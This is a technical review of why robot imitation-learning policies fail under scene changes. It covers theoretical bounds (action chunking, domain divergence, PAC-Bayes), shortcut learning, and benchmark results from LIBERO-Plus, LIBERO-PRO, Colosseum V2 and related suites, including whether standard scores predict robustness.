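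In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question the usual explanation for chunking's success. They show that, under smooth, deterministic dynamics, a policy that chooses one action at a time can incur a loss on the order of $2^T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a distance between actions. With chunks of $k$ steps, the loss is at most on the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$. Over 100 steps, chunks of 20 reduce the multiplier of $\varepsilon$ from about $10^{30}$ to about four million. But a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step from the image $k$ steps earlier, has the same upper bound. When the commands are absolute positions that the robot reaches almost immediately, the loss again grows quadratically, to about $T^2\varepsilon$ for single actions and $T^2\varepsilon/k$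 for chunked or delayed policies.

In simulation, delay accounts for much of the benefit of chunking. On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured success rates of 68.9% for single actions, 89.2% for chunks and 94.0% for the delayed policy. On Tool Hang, a precise insertion task from another benchmark, single actions succeeded 28.0% of the time, chunks 75.2% and the delayed policy 51.6%, so delay explained only about half the improvement. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. They conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining predictions made from several past images.

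The argument for delay is that an earlier image is a safer basis for action because the robot has had less time to drift, so the image is more like the training data. This holds if the starting states in training and test come from the same distribution, but in a changed scene they do not. If the table is new, an image from twenty steps earlier also shows the new table, so using it does not remove that difference from the training data.

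The stability results also assume that the policy's input is the physical state of the robot and objects. A policy with a camera acts on an image of that state, and changing the camera position or the tablecloth changes the image. The same network therefore computes a different function from state to action in the new scene, and training in the old scene does not ensure that this function is stable or even smooth.

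A policy's risk of failure also depends on how the robot encodes and executes actions. OpenVLA's action bins add a rounding error that more demonstrations cannot remove. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this error grows only polynomially with the task's length if the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably smooth. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) analyses the controller that turns commanded positions into motor forces. The bound on failure is tightest for a compliant, heavily damped controller and loosest for a stiff, lightly damped one, so a lower validation loss does not always mean a lower risk of failure.

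### How far the error can rise in a new scene

A bound from machine learning addresses the missing quantity, the error rate in the new scene. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) published it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It covers classifiers with two possible outputs, so imagine a policy $h$ that only has to choose between moving left and moving right. If $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ are its error rates in the old and new scenes, then

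$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The divergence $d$ measures how differently the two sets of images can affect policies from the class $\mathcal{H}$ that the network could represent. For any two policies in that class, take the fraction of images on which they disagree, once in the old scene and once in the new. Half of $d$ is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs:

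$$\tfrac{1}{2}d = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\text{new}}[h\neq h'] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[h\neq h']\Big|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any one policy in the class could achieve, and $h^*$ is the policy that achieves it. In the new scene, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. In the old scene, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher in the new scene. Adding these up gives the bound.

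The two kinds of shift affect different terms. When the wallpaper changes, some policy could still be right in both scenes, so $\lambda$ is close to zero and the difficulty is in $d$. When the camera moves, the correct response to an image with the bottle left of centre may be to reach left in the old scene and straight ahead in the new one. If nothing else in the image shows where the camera is, no single policy can be right in both scenes, so $\lambda$ is large. More demonstrations from the old camera position would not reduce it.

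For camera images, the bound is rarely useful in practice. Computing $d$ means searching over all pairs of networks that the architecture could represent. A large class typically contains two networks that agree on every image of the old table and disagree on every image of the new one, because the tablecloths are easy to tell apart. Then $\tfrac12 d$ is close to 1, and the bound only limits the error rate to at most about 100%. The bound is the same for a policy that ignores the tablecloth and for one that depends on it. Estimating $d$ from images also requires a sample that is large relative to the complexity of the class, so networks with millions of parameters need a very large sample. Finally, $\lambda$ depends on the correct actions in the new scene, and anyone who had those could measure the policy's error directly.

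Even small values give a useless bound over a whole task. Suppose the policy's error rate is 0.001 in the old scene, $\tfrac12 d$ is 0.019 and $\lambda$ is zero. The error rate in the new scene is then at most 0.02. At that rate, the sum for compounding errors gives an upper limit of 101 wrong steps in a 100-step task.

### A shortcut with two inputs

Training can produce a policy that fails in a new scene even when a better policy fits the data equally well. In a simple example, the correct action equals the object's position $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The policy receives both $x$ and a background cue $b$, which equals $x$ in every demonstration, perhaps because the operator always laid out the table in the same way. The policy is linear, with output $w_x x + w_b b$.

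Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is one half each. If $b$ is independent of $x$ at test time, with the same mean and variance, the policy outputs $(x+b)/2$ where it should output $x$. Its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x-b}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

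which is half the variance of the action. The training error was zero, and so was the error on any held-out demonstration from the same table.

Now let $b$ be independent of $x$ in a fraction $p$ of the demonstrations, so that the correlation between them is $\rho = 1-p$. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\mu$ on the squared weights, gives

$$w_x = \frac{1+\mu-\rho^2}{(1+\mu)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_b = \frac{\mu\rho}{(1+\mu)^2-\rho^2}$$

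when there are many demonstrations. With $\mu = 0.01$, a few varied demonstrations go a long way:

| Share of demonstrations with an independent cue | Weight on position | Weight on cue | Squared error at test, as a share of the action's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The number of demonstrations does not appear in these formulas. Adding a thousand more from the same arrangement would leave the weight on the cue at one half, whereas replacing one demonstration in ten with a varied one reduces it to nearly zero. Without the penalty, a single demonstration in which $b$ differs from $x$ would reduce it to exactly zero. The shortcut persists because the fitting method penalises large weights, and splitting the weight between two inputs keeps both weights small.

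This preference also favours strong cues. Suppose the cue is three times as large as the position, so $b = 3x$ in training. The minimum-norm policy then gets 90% of its output from $b$. When the cue becomes independent, the squared error is 1.62 times the variance of the action, which is worse than always outputting the average action. A background that fills most of the image might have a similar advantage over a small bottle, though the inputs in this example are not pixels.

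The example gives $x$ as a number, but a deep network has to learn to find the bottle in the image. That may be much harder than recognising a background, so the network may learn the background first. Its training also has no simple minimum-norm solution, and pretraining affects which features are easy to use. Real datasets also contain few backgrounds. If 50 demonstrations use five tablecloths, the backgrounds are not independent draws of $b$, and a network with enough parameters can learn a separate rule for each cloth. The example supports the claim that breaking a correlation matters more than collecting more data that preserve it, but it does not support 10% as a target for a real dataset.

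The same reasoning applies to datasets pooled from many laboratories, the subject of Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They consider two sub-datasets with no camera viewpoints or object positions in common. Within each one, viewpoint and position are independent. In the pooled data they are not, because the viewpoint reveals which laboratory made the recording and therefore which positions are possible. Measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is

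$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of viewpoint and position in both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one position per laboratory, the value is 1. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each, it falls to a third.

Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within each sub-dataset weakens shortcuts, but their measure of dependence falls because it is divided by a larger total entropy. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty and carries exactly one bit of information about the position. If both laboratories use the same viewpoints equally often, this overlap removes the dependence itself, and the viewpoint carries no information about the position. Their second result supports this with a bound that reaches zero when the two laboratories' sets of viewpoints and positions coincide, but that is correct only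 if the frequencies also match.

### Guarantees for new environments

Some theorems give usable performance bounds for environments the robot has never seen. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a policy drawn at random from a learned distribution. They trained a network on demonstrations so that a short random vector selects among different ways of doing the task. They then ran the policies in $N$ further simulated environments and adjusted the vector's distribution, keeping the network's weights fixed.

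If $P_0$ is the distribution before this adjustment and $P$ the one after it, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $N$ environments,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, which is the failure rate if the task is scored as success or failure. The first term on the right is the average cost in the $N$ training environments. The KL divergence measures how far the adjustment moved the distribution, so the bound is looser for policies that depend more on the particular environments used to tune them.

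Ren and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 and used a somewhat tighter version of the bound. In simulation, every measured success rate was above the guaranteed one:

| Task | Environments used for tuning | Guaranteed success | Measured in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
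| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Navigating past furniture | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | not tested |

The guarantees are close enough to the measurements to be informative, which is unusual for bounds on neural networks. They hold only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the $N$ used for tuning. In the navigation task, the tables, chairs and their positions changed, but every environment was the same simulated home. The 74.1% figure therefore applies to new furniture in that home, but not to other homes.

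The theorem does not cover trials on a real robot, because they fall outside the simulated distribution. In the easier pushing task, two of the three sets of 15 real trials fell below the guaranteed success rate, at 80.0% and 86.7%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics were the cause. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since 39 successes in 45 trials are compatible with true rates from about 74% to 94%.

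In the formula, $N$ is the number of independently drawn environments, so fifty demonstrations in one kitchen count as one sample. Even if the tuning leaves the distribution unchanged, the square root is about 0.05 for 2,000 environments, 0.27 for 50 and 1.6 for one. Since a failure rate cannot exceed 1, the bound for one environment guarantees nothing. The theory thus gives a reason to collect data in many places, but only experiments can show how many a particular policy needs.

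### What a policy's internal representation retains

In *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, Wang (2025) bounds a different gap, the policy's average loss over the whole distribution of situations minus its loss on the training data. This gap concerns how well the policy predicts actions, and the success rate may fall by much more or much less. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct action, $Z$ the network's internal representation of the input, $\phi$ the encoder that produces $Z$, and $S$ the training set. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

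$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y) + I(\phi;S) + 1}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is what the representation retains about the input beyond what the action already reveals, such as the pattern of the tablecloth. The second is how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. It vanishes if the developer freezes a pretrained encoder that has never seen the robot data.

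Wang concludes from this that practitioners should compress the representation and freeze or only lightly fine-tune a large pretrained encoder. This advice holds only if the training loss stays low, and Wang warns that both measures often raise it. For example, a policy that always output the same action would have almost no gap but would be useless. Wang also argues that demonstrations should include more varied actions for the same input, because this makes the fitted solution less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. That argument relies on several approximations and shows only that an upper bound falls. Wang does not test it on a robot.

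The bound also assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the policy will run. Consecutive frames of one demonstration are nearly identical, so 700 frames are worth far fewer than 700 independent examples. More seriously, the first term does not penalise a perfect shortcut. In the example with two inputs, the background $b$, the position $x$ and the action were all equal in training. Neither input adds information once the action is known, so the term is zero whether a representation keeps only the position or only the background. If the background varied independently, keeping it alongside the position would make the term positive, and compression would favour discarding it.

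## Controlled tests that change one feature of the scene

To find out which changes of scene do the most harm, researchers change one feature, such as the lamp, the table or the camera, keep everything else the same, and run the policy again. Such tests are needed because theory does not show which changes matter most, since that depends on what a particular network has learnt to use. Researchers have run them in simulation since at least 2021 and, less often, on real robots. Good recent policies lose little performance when only the lighting changes, and much more when the camera moves or the arm starts in a new pose. Results differ on what happens when two changes are combined.

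### Early tests in simulation and on one robot

KitchenShift (2021) was an early simulated benchmark of this kind. According to Xie and colleagues, it varied seven factors, including lighting, camera view and texture, with fewer than ten settings of each. With so few settings, one unusually difficult texture can determine the overall texture score. Factor World (2023) has 11 factors, with more than 100 settings of each. It also uses different textures for training and testing (81 images each) and different distractor objects (100 for training and 70 for testing).

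Xie and colleagues used three of Factor World's 19 tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door) and seven of its factors. A script with access to every object's position produced 2,000 demonstrations for the first task and 1,000 for each of the others. The demonstrations came from 5 to 100 scenes, each with its own values for factors such as table texture, lighting and camera position. LIBERO's demonstrations contain almost no such variation. A policy in Factor World has an easier problem because it is tested on new values of factors that already varied in training.

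With five training scenes, the largest generalisation gap for any factor was about 40 points, and with 100 scenes every gap was below 10. New backgrounds, distractors and lighting did the least harm. New table textures and camera positions did more harm. New table positions were about as harmful as new table textures, and new object textures were about as harmful as new camera positions. The camera moved by at most 2.5 centimetres in each direction. There is no common scale for comparing a camera movement with a change of table texture, so the ranking holds only for changes of the sizes tested.

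Xie and colleagues' real robot had wheels, one arm and a camera in its head. Its policy used RT-1, a transformer network that, like OpenVLA, outputs actions in bins. The robot had to pick up one of six objects, such as a Pepsi can, from a cabinet top with an acrylic wall behind it. They changed the table texture by covering the cabinet top with patterned paper, and the background by covering the wall with the same paper. They changed the lighting with bright LEDs and coloured filters, and the camera's view by turning the robot's head.

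| Change | New values tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera orientation | 2 | 45.8% |

With 12 rollouts per value, these results support sorting the five factors into two groups better than they support ranking all five. The difference between lighting and distractors could easily be due to chance. The difference between distractors and table textures is 28 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 46 if the rollouts are independent.

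The same patterned paper covered the table and the wall, so the pattern itself cannot explain why new table textures did much more harm than new backgrounds. One possible reason is that the table surrounds the object in the image, so a new pattern there makes the object harder to find. Another is that the training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The camera result is similarly hard to interpret because the head had the same orientation in every demonstration. A factor's place in the results table therefore partly reflects how much it varied in the training data.

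The first Colosseum benchmark (2024) made one change at a time to 20 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Morgan and colleagues, who built its successor, point out that its simulator was slow and ran only one scene at a time, which limited the number of rollouts. Most of the policies its developers tested predicted a few key gripper positions and left the motion between them to a planner. Its results are therefore weak evidence about later policies, which output continuous motion and often start from a pretrained vision-language model.

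### Seven factors on LIBERO

Fei and colleagues applied the same approach to the 40 LIBERO tasks that most developers use. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, varies the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the wall and surface textures, the image quality (through blur, fog and similar faults) and the object layout. It divides these factors into 21 components and varies each separately. The lighting components, for example, include colour, direction, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows.

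Four of the ten models tested belong to the OpenVLA-OFT family, so the averages in the last column are weighted towards that design. All the scores except those for unchanged scenes come from the finished benchmark.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | pi-0 | pi-0-FAST | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 90.6 |
| Camera | 56.4 | 13.8 | 65.1 | 26.1 |
| Starting pose | 31.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 26.6 |
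| Image quality | 75.8 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 49.1 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 58.5 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Textures | 93.3 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 71.6 |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes behind the largest falls in performance as modest, but only some are. Other tests move the camera between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene, which makes a table look quite different to a person too. Small changes can still reduce performance, since Huang and colleagues' policy performed worse when the camera turned in place by at most 10 degrees.

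The camera average also combines results from policies that use different cameras. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA use only the camera that the benchmark moves, and none of them succeeded in more than 2.2% of the camera tests. Much of OpenVLA-OFT's higher score comes from its wrist camera, which Fei and colleagues also credit with much of the resistance to new lighting. The wrist camera cannot explain all of that resistance, because a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it still scored 76.8% under new lighting.

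A wrist camera does not help with a new starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT scored 31.9% with it and 38.7% without it. This makes sense because the wrist camera moves with the arm, so its first image is unfamiliar if the arm starts somewhere new. The benchmark changes the joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 in total, which is at most about 29 degrees if the unit is the radian. The table, the objects and the main camera stay where they were, but the arm starts in a position that no demonstration began from, much as if it had drifted there. A policy that can steer the arm back to the usual path recovers after a second or two, whereas a moved camera affects every image in the rollout.

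Averages over all 40 tasks hide large differences between suites, so an overall ranking of factors can be wrong for a particular task and policy. Pi-0-FAST scored 95.3% under new lighting on LIBERO-Goal but only 37.0% on LIBERO-Spatial. It scored 87.2% on LIBERO-Spatial with the camera moved, so new lighting lowered its score far more there than moving the camera did. OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.3% under camera changes on LIBERO-Spatial but 38.9% on LIBERO-Object. It uses separately fine-tuned weights for each suite, so that difference may come from the weights as well as the tasks.

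### Why some LIBERO-PRO scores fall to zero

Zhou and colleagues report that models with over 90% success on standard LIBERO fall to 0.0% in their version, LIBERO-PRO. LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change separately, but only two of them regularly reduce success to zero.

The changes affect the appearance or size of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surrounding environment. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, pi-0 and pi-0.5 50 times on each task. Two tasks from LIBERO-Goal give an idea of the results, in percentages:

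| Task and policy | Unchanged | Altered objects | New environment | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate, OpenVLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl onto plate, pi-0 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl onto plate, pi-0.5 | 90 | 90 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bowl into top drawer, OpenVLA | 88 | 88 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl into top drawer, pi-0 | 76 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl into top drawer, pi-0.5 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 2 |

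Recolouring or resizing objects, or paraphrasing the instructions, barely changed success rates. When the objects moved to other parts of the scene, OpenVLA and pi-0 failed on every LIBERO-Goal task. Pi-0.5 averaged 38%, but few tasks had a success rate near that average. It succeeded in 94% of attempts at the drawer task and 98% of attempts to put the cream cheese in the bowl, but never put the bowl on the plate or the stove. Kingetsu and colleagues saw the same all-or-nothing pattern when they moved objects.

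The zero scores on tests with a different task have another cause. In these tests the instruction names a new object or action, but the scene may look much as it did for the old task. A policy that relies on the scene and ignores the instruction carries out the old task perfectly and scores zero. This is a serious failure to follow instructions, but such a policy might still cope well with a visual change such as a new lamp.

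The environment tests in LIBERO-PRO gave the most erratic results. In the new environment, pi-0.5 always put the bowl in the drawer but almost never put it on the plate. Zhou and colleagues describe the new environment as a change in the background's appearance, but they made the change by moving the task into another of LIBERO's five built-in environments, which may have different furniture as well as different walls. In LIBERO-Plus, where only the textures changed, pi-0 still succeeded 81% of the time, so the low scores in LIBERO-PRO are weak evidence that policies cannot tolerate new background textures.

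The two benchmarks' results on object positions also seem to conflict, since pi-0 scored 69% with new layouts in LIBERO-Plus. This is partly because many of the LIBERO-Plus layout tests add objects and leave the target in place. LIBERO-PRO also moves every object that the robot can handle, placing them in regions that the demonstrations did not use.

### Nineteen changes in Colosseum V2

Colosseum V2 (2026) has harder tasks than LIBERO, such as hammering a nail, plugging in a charger and using two arms to pour from a pot. Eleven of its 19 changes are visual, four alter the instruction, three alter the size or starting position of objects, and the last applies all the others at once. Morgan and colleagues ran 200 rollouts for every combination of task and change, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points.

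Morgan and colleagues compared ACT with pi-0.5, training each on 100 demonstrations per task recorded without visual changes. Under the visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by about 29% on average, both with one arm and with two. Pi-0.5's fell by 7.7% with one arm and 9.9% with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that pretraining and a larger vision network (about 400 million parameters, against ACT's 11 million) made pi-0.5 more robust. This is plausible, but they did not test the two separately. If these falls are in percentage points, pi-0.5's lower starting success rates also limited how far it could fall. In unchanged scenes, it averaged 21.2% with one arm and 12.6% with two, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT.

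Differences in training may explain some of pi-0.5's low scores. On the one-armed tasks, ACT trained for 130,000 steps on batches of 256 examples and pi-0.5 for 500,000 steps on batches of four, so ACT processed about 17 times as many examples. Morgan and colleagues note that these settings are standard for each kind of model. Even so, the comparison might have been different if pi-0.5 had trained for longer.

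New starting positions for the objects were the main cause of losses in the action group. They reduced success by 21.8% for ACT and 12.9% for pi-0.5 with one arm, and by 40.9% and 51.4% with two. Changing the size of the handled object did not reduce success and sometimes raised it, since a larger banana is easier to scoop up. For pi-0.5 with two arms, the average relative loss over the whole group was only 4.1%, which obscures the large effect of starting positions. If the 51.4% is also a relative loss, the two changes of size must have raised success by about a fifth on average.

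### Results from late 2026

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recently released models on all 10,030 variants, three times each. The models averaged 97.4% in unchanged scenes, 95.4% under new lighting, 87.8% with new textures, 82.5% with degraded images and 80.0% with new layouts. They averaged only 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% with a new starting pose, but both figures are more than double the averages for Fei and colleagues' ten models.

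Each of the six models scored lowest either when the camera was moved or when the robot started in a new pose. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 scored 64.4% with the camera moved and 38.4% with a new starting pose, whereas Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 40.2% and 55.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the change in starting pose as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment, but the benchmark varies only the arm's initial joint angles. They consider only three of their six evaluations fully faithful to the official procedures, and the averages for those three are similar, at 59.9% for the camera and 61.9% for the starting pose.

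The comparison with 2025 slightly favours the newer models, because Fei and colleagues discarded tests that all or most of their own models had solved when they assembled the benchmark. This lowers the scores of those models but not necessarily the scores of later ones, which may fail on different tests. The effect looks small. OpenVLA-OFT's camera score fell from 59.7% to 56.4% after the filtering, and its lighting score rose.

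*ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that also learns to predict future video, with extra weight on the parts of the future that depend on the robot's actions. It reports a total of 87.8%, higher than any in Wang and colleagues' comparison and ahead of 85.7% for pi-0.5. The paper defines the total as the pooled success rate over all the tests, but its scores for the seven factors, weighted by the number of tests for each, give only about 82.8%. The same calculation for pi-0.5 gives 85.6%, which agrees with the published total. The lead over pi-0.5 is therefore doubtful, and the mid-80s is a safer figure for the best of these policies.

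A new starting pose need not be a weakness. In the same paper, the new policy scored 96.2% on it, and a model called X-VLA scored 89.7%. Both scored much lower on camera changes, at 60.9% and 23.4%. The best camera score among the policies listed is 75.8%, for Cosmos Policy, another model that learns from video prediction. Further training on scenes with moved cameras can raise camera scores above 90%, but those scores no longer measure how a policy handles a change it wasn't trained on. In 14 of the table's 15 rows, the lowest score is for the camera or the starting pose. The exception is the new policy, which scored slightly lower on object layouts than on camera changes.

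*ΔWAM* also gives results for RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven factors to two-armed tasks. Five of the six policies with results there scored lowest when the camera changed, at 19.1% to 30.4%. Pi-0.5 scored lowest when the starting pose changed, at 27.6%. Other results differed greatly between the benchmarks. Under new lighting, pi-0.5 scored 96.9% on LIBERO-Plus but 49.6% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, where it scored 78.4% without any change. Under new layouts, the new policy scored 58.4% on LIBERO-Plus and 91.3% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Camera changes thus cause difficulty on both benchmarks, but a policy's tolerance of new lighting or layouts on one is a poor guide to its tolerance on the other.

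Scores for the same model can also differ widely between evaluations. *ΔWAM* lists pi-0 twice, with the original results and with those from a rerun. In the rerun, pi-0's camera score was 61.0%, up from 13.8%, and its total was 69.4%, up from 53.6%, even though its standard score was three points lower. For FastWAM, the paper lists a total of 51.5%, while Wang and colleagues' factor scores imply about 69%. Different trained weights or settings could explain this. Pi-0's very low camera score in 2025 should therefore not be treated as a fixed property of the model. The starting pose and the camera are still its two worst factors in the rerun, so the evidence about which factors lower scores most is stronger than the evidence about how well individual models perform.

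In the *LIBERO-MOR* benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues (November 2026) applied 22 single disturbances to images, instructions, proprioception, motor commands and the scene, each at three strengths. They tested seven models in 93,800 rollouts. Success rates fell from 79–97% without a disturbance to 40–63% with one.

In LIBERO-MOR, blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, and the models kept an average of 33% of their original success rate. They kept 39% when noise was added to the reported position of the gripper, and 78% when an irrelevant object was added to the scene. These figures are compatible with the ranking from LIBERO-Plus because LIBERO-MOR includes no new starting poses for the arm, and many of its disturbances are faults in the robot's equipment. Unlike new wallpaper, blocking the view can also remove information that any policy would need to choose the right action.

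The strength of a disturbance mattered greatly for some models. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its success under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. It is odd that mild blur removed about a third of TBD-VLA's successes but much stronger blur removed no more. The step limit may explain this. Chen and colleagues state that all rollouts stop after 220 steps, but the usual limit for LIBERO-Long, which supplies a quarter of the tasks, is 520. A policy could hardly score 97% in unchanged scenes under the shorter limit, so that limit may have cut off long tasks only in the disturbed rollouts. If so, part of the measured loss would come from the step limit rather than the disturbances. This would affect the size of the losses more than the ranking of the disturbances.

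### Whether two changes make each other worse

All these tests change one factor at a time, but a robot in a new kitchen faces many changes together. Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs of changes do not compound, because the results for 16 of their 21 pairs were within 6% of the result for the more harmful change alone. Fei and colleagues found a negative interaction for every pair they tested. The two papers use different measures, so their results might agree if put on the same scale.

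Fei and colleagues' measure is a covariance among successful rollouts only. That raises a suspicion, because selecting on an outcome can create a correlation between causes that have nothing to do with each other. Here it does not. The covariance is zero when each change removes its usual fraction of the successes, which is what happens if the two cause failures independently. Other patterns give a positive or negative result. In this table, $s_{00}$ is the standard success rate, and the separate changes leave fractions $a$ and $b$ of it, with $b$ the smaller. The example is the earlier one, with 100% success in familiar scenes and 90% and 60% under the separate changes:

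| How the changes combine | Success under both | Example | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more harmful one matters | $b\,s_{00}$ | 60% | positive |
| Failures are independent | $ab\,s_{00}$ | 54% | zero |
| The two losses add up | $(a+b-1)\,s_{00}$ | 50% | negative |

The covariances were negative for OpenVLA-OFT, the policy that Fei and colleagues tested. They would have been positive if the pattern that Xie and colleagues found had also held for this policy.

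Fei and colleagues also publish the success rates themselves, so both measures can be calculated from the same data. Four of the fifteen pairs are in this table, which assumes a standard score of 97.1%:

| Changes | Success under each alone | Expected if independent | Observed | Compared with the more harmful change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% | −20% |
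| Textures and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% | −34% |
| Starting pose and image noise | 39.1%, 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% | −43% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% | −51% |

On Xie and colleagues' measure, success rates under all fifteen pairs of changes are 18% to 51% lower than under the more harmful change alone. They are also 3 to 13 percentage points lower than they would be if the two changes caused failures independently. By Fei and colleagues' own test, 12 of the 15 interactions are significant at the 5% level. That test probably overstates the certainty because it treats rollouts of the same task as independent, but all 15 interactions are in the same direction. The findings still conflict when compared on a common scale.

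However, Xie and colleagues' evidence against compounding is weaker than it looks. If failures were independent, their real robot would have succeeded in 51% of rollouts with new table textures and backgrounds, and 46% with new table textures and distractors. The observed rates were 55.6% and 50.0%. With 36 rollouts per combination, each difference amounts to one or two rollouts, which is too few to distinguish independent failures from an absence of compounding. In simulation, a pair of changes with independent failures would also fall inside the 6% band whenever the milder change removed less than 6% of the successes.

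Averaging over tasks can also hide compounding. If a policy succeeds at half the tasks under any change and fails at the other half under every change, its success rate is 50% under either change alone and 50% under both. The second change then looks harmless, but only because the first had already caused every possible failure. Xie and colleagues averaged over three quite different simulated tasks. Differences between tasks also push Fei and colleagues' covariance upwards, which makes their negative values harder to dismiss.

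The conflict may also reflect differences in the policies' training data. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in scenes where every factor varied, and their tests on the robot paired the factors that had varied most in the training data. OpenVLA-OFT learnt LIBERO's tasks from demonstrations with almost no variation in any of these factors. A policy that has learnt to ignore the table's texture may handle a new texture equally well with or without another change. No study has yet trained one type of policy both with and without this variation and tested it on the same pairs of changes.

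Fei and colleagues' results are the better guide for a policy that learnt in one scene. If all six changes in their pair tests were made at once and caused failures independently, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate would be about 9%, compared with 39% if only the most harmful change mattered. Even 9% may be too high, because every pair of changes lowered the success rate more than independent failures would.

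## Whether a higher standard score brings a higher score in changed scenes

People choosing between policies usually have little to go on besides published standard scores. Most policies do worse when the scene changes, but these scores would still be enough to choose by if the best policy in familiar scenes were also the best in changed ones. In comparisons across models, when standard scores are far apart, the higher one usually goes with better results in changed scenes. Among the best recent policies, whose standard scores differ by a few points, the standard score is a poor guide to which will do better in changed scenes.

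### Ten models on LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues report a standard score and a shifted score for ten models. The shifted score is the success rate over all the LIBERO-Plus tests, including those that change only the wording of the instruction.

| Model | Standard score | Shifted score | Standard rank | Shifted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 67.9 | 1 | 3 |
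| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 4 | 5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 5 | 7 |
| pi-0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 39.0 | 7 | 8 |
| pi-0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 8 | 4 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 25.0 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

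$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.82$$

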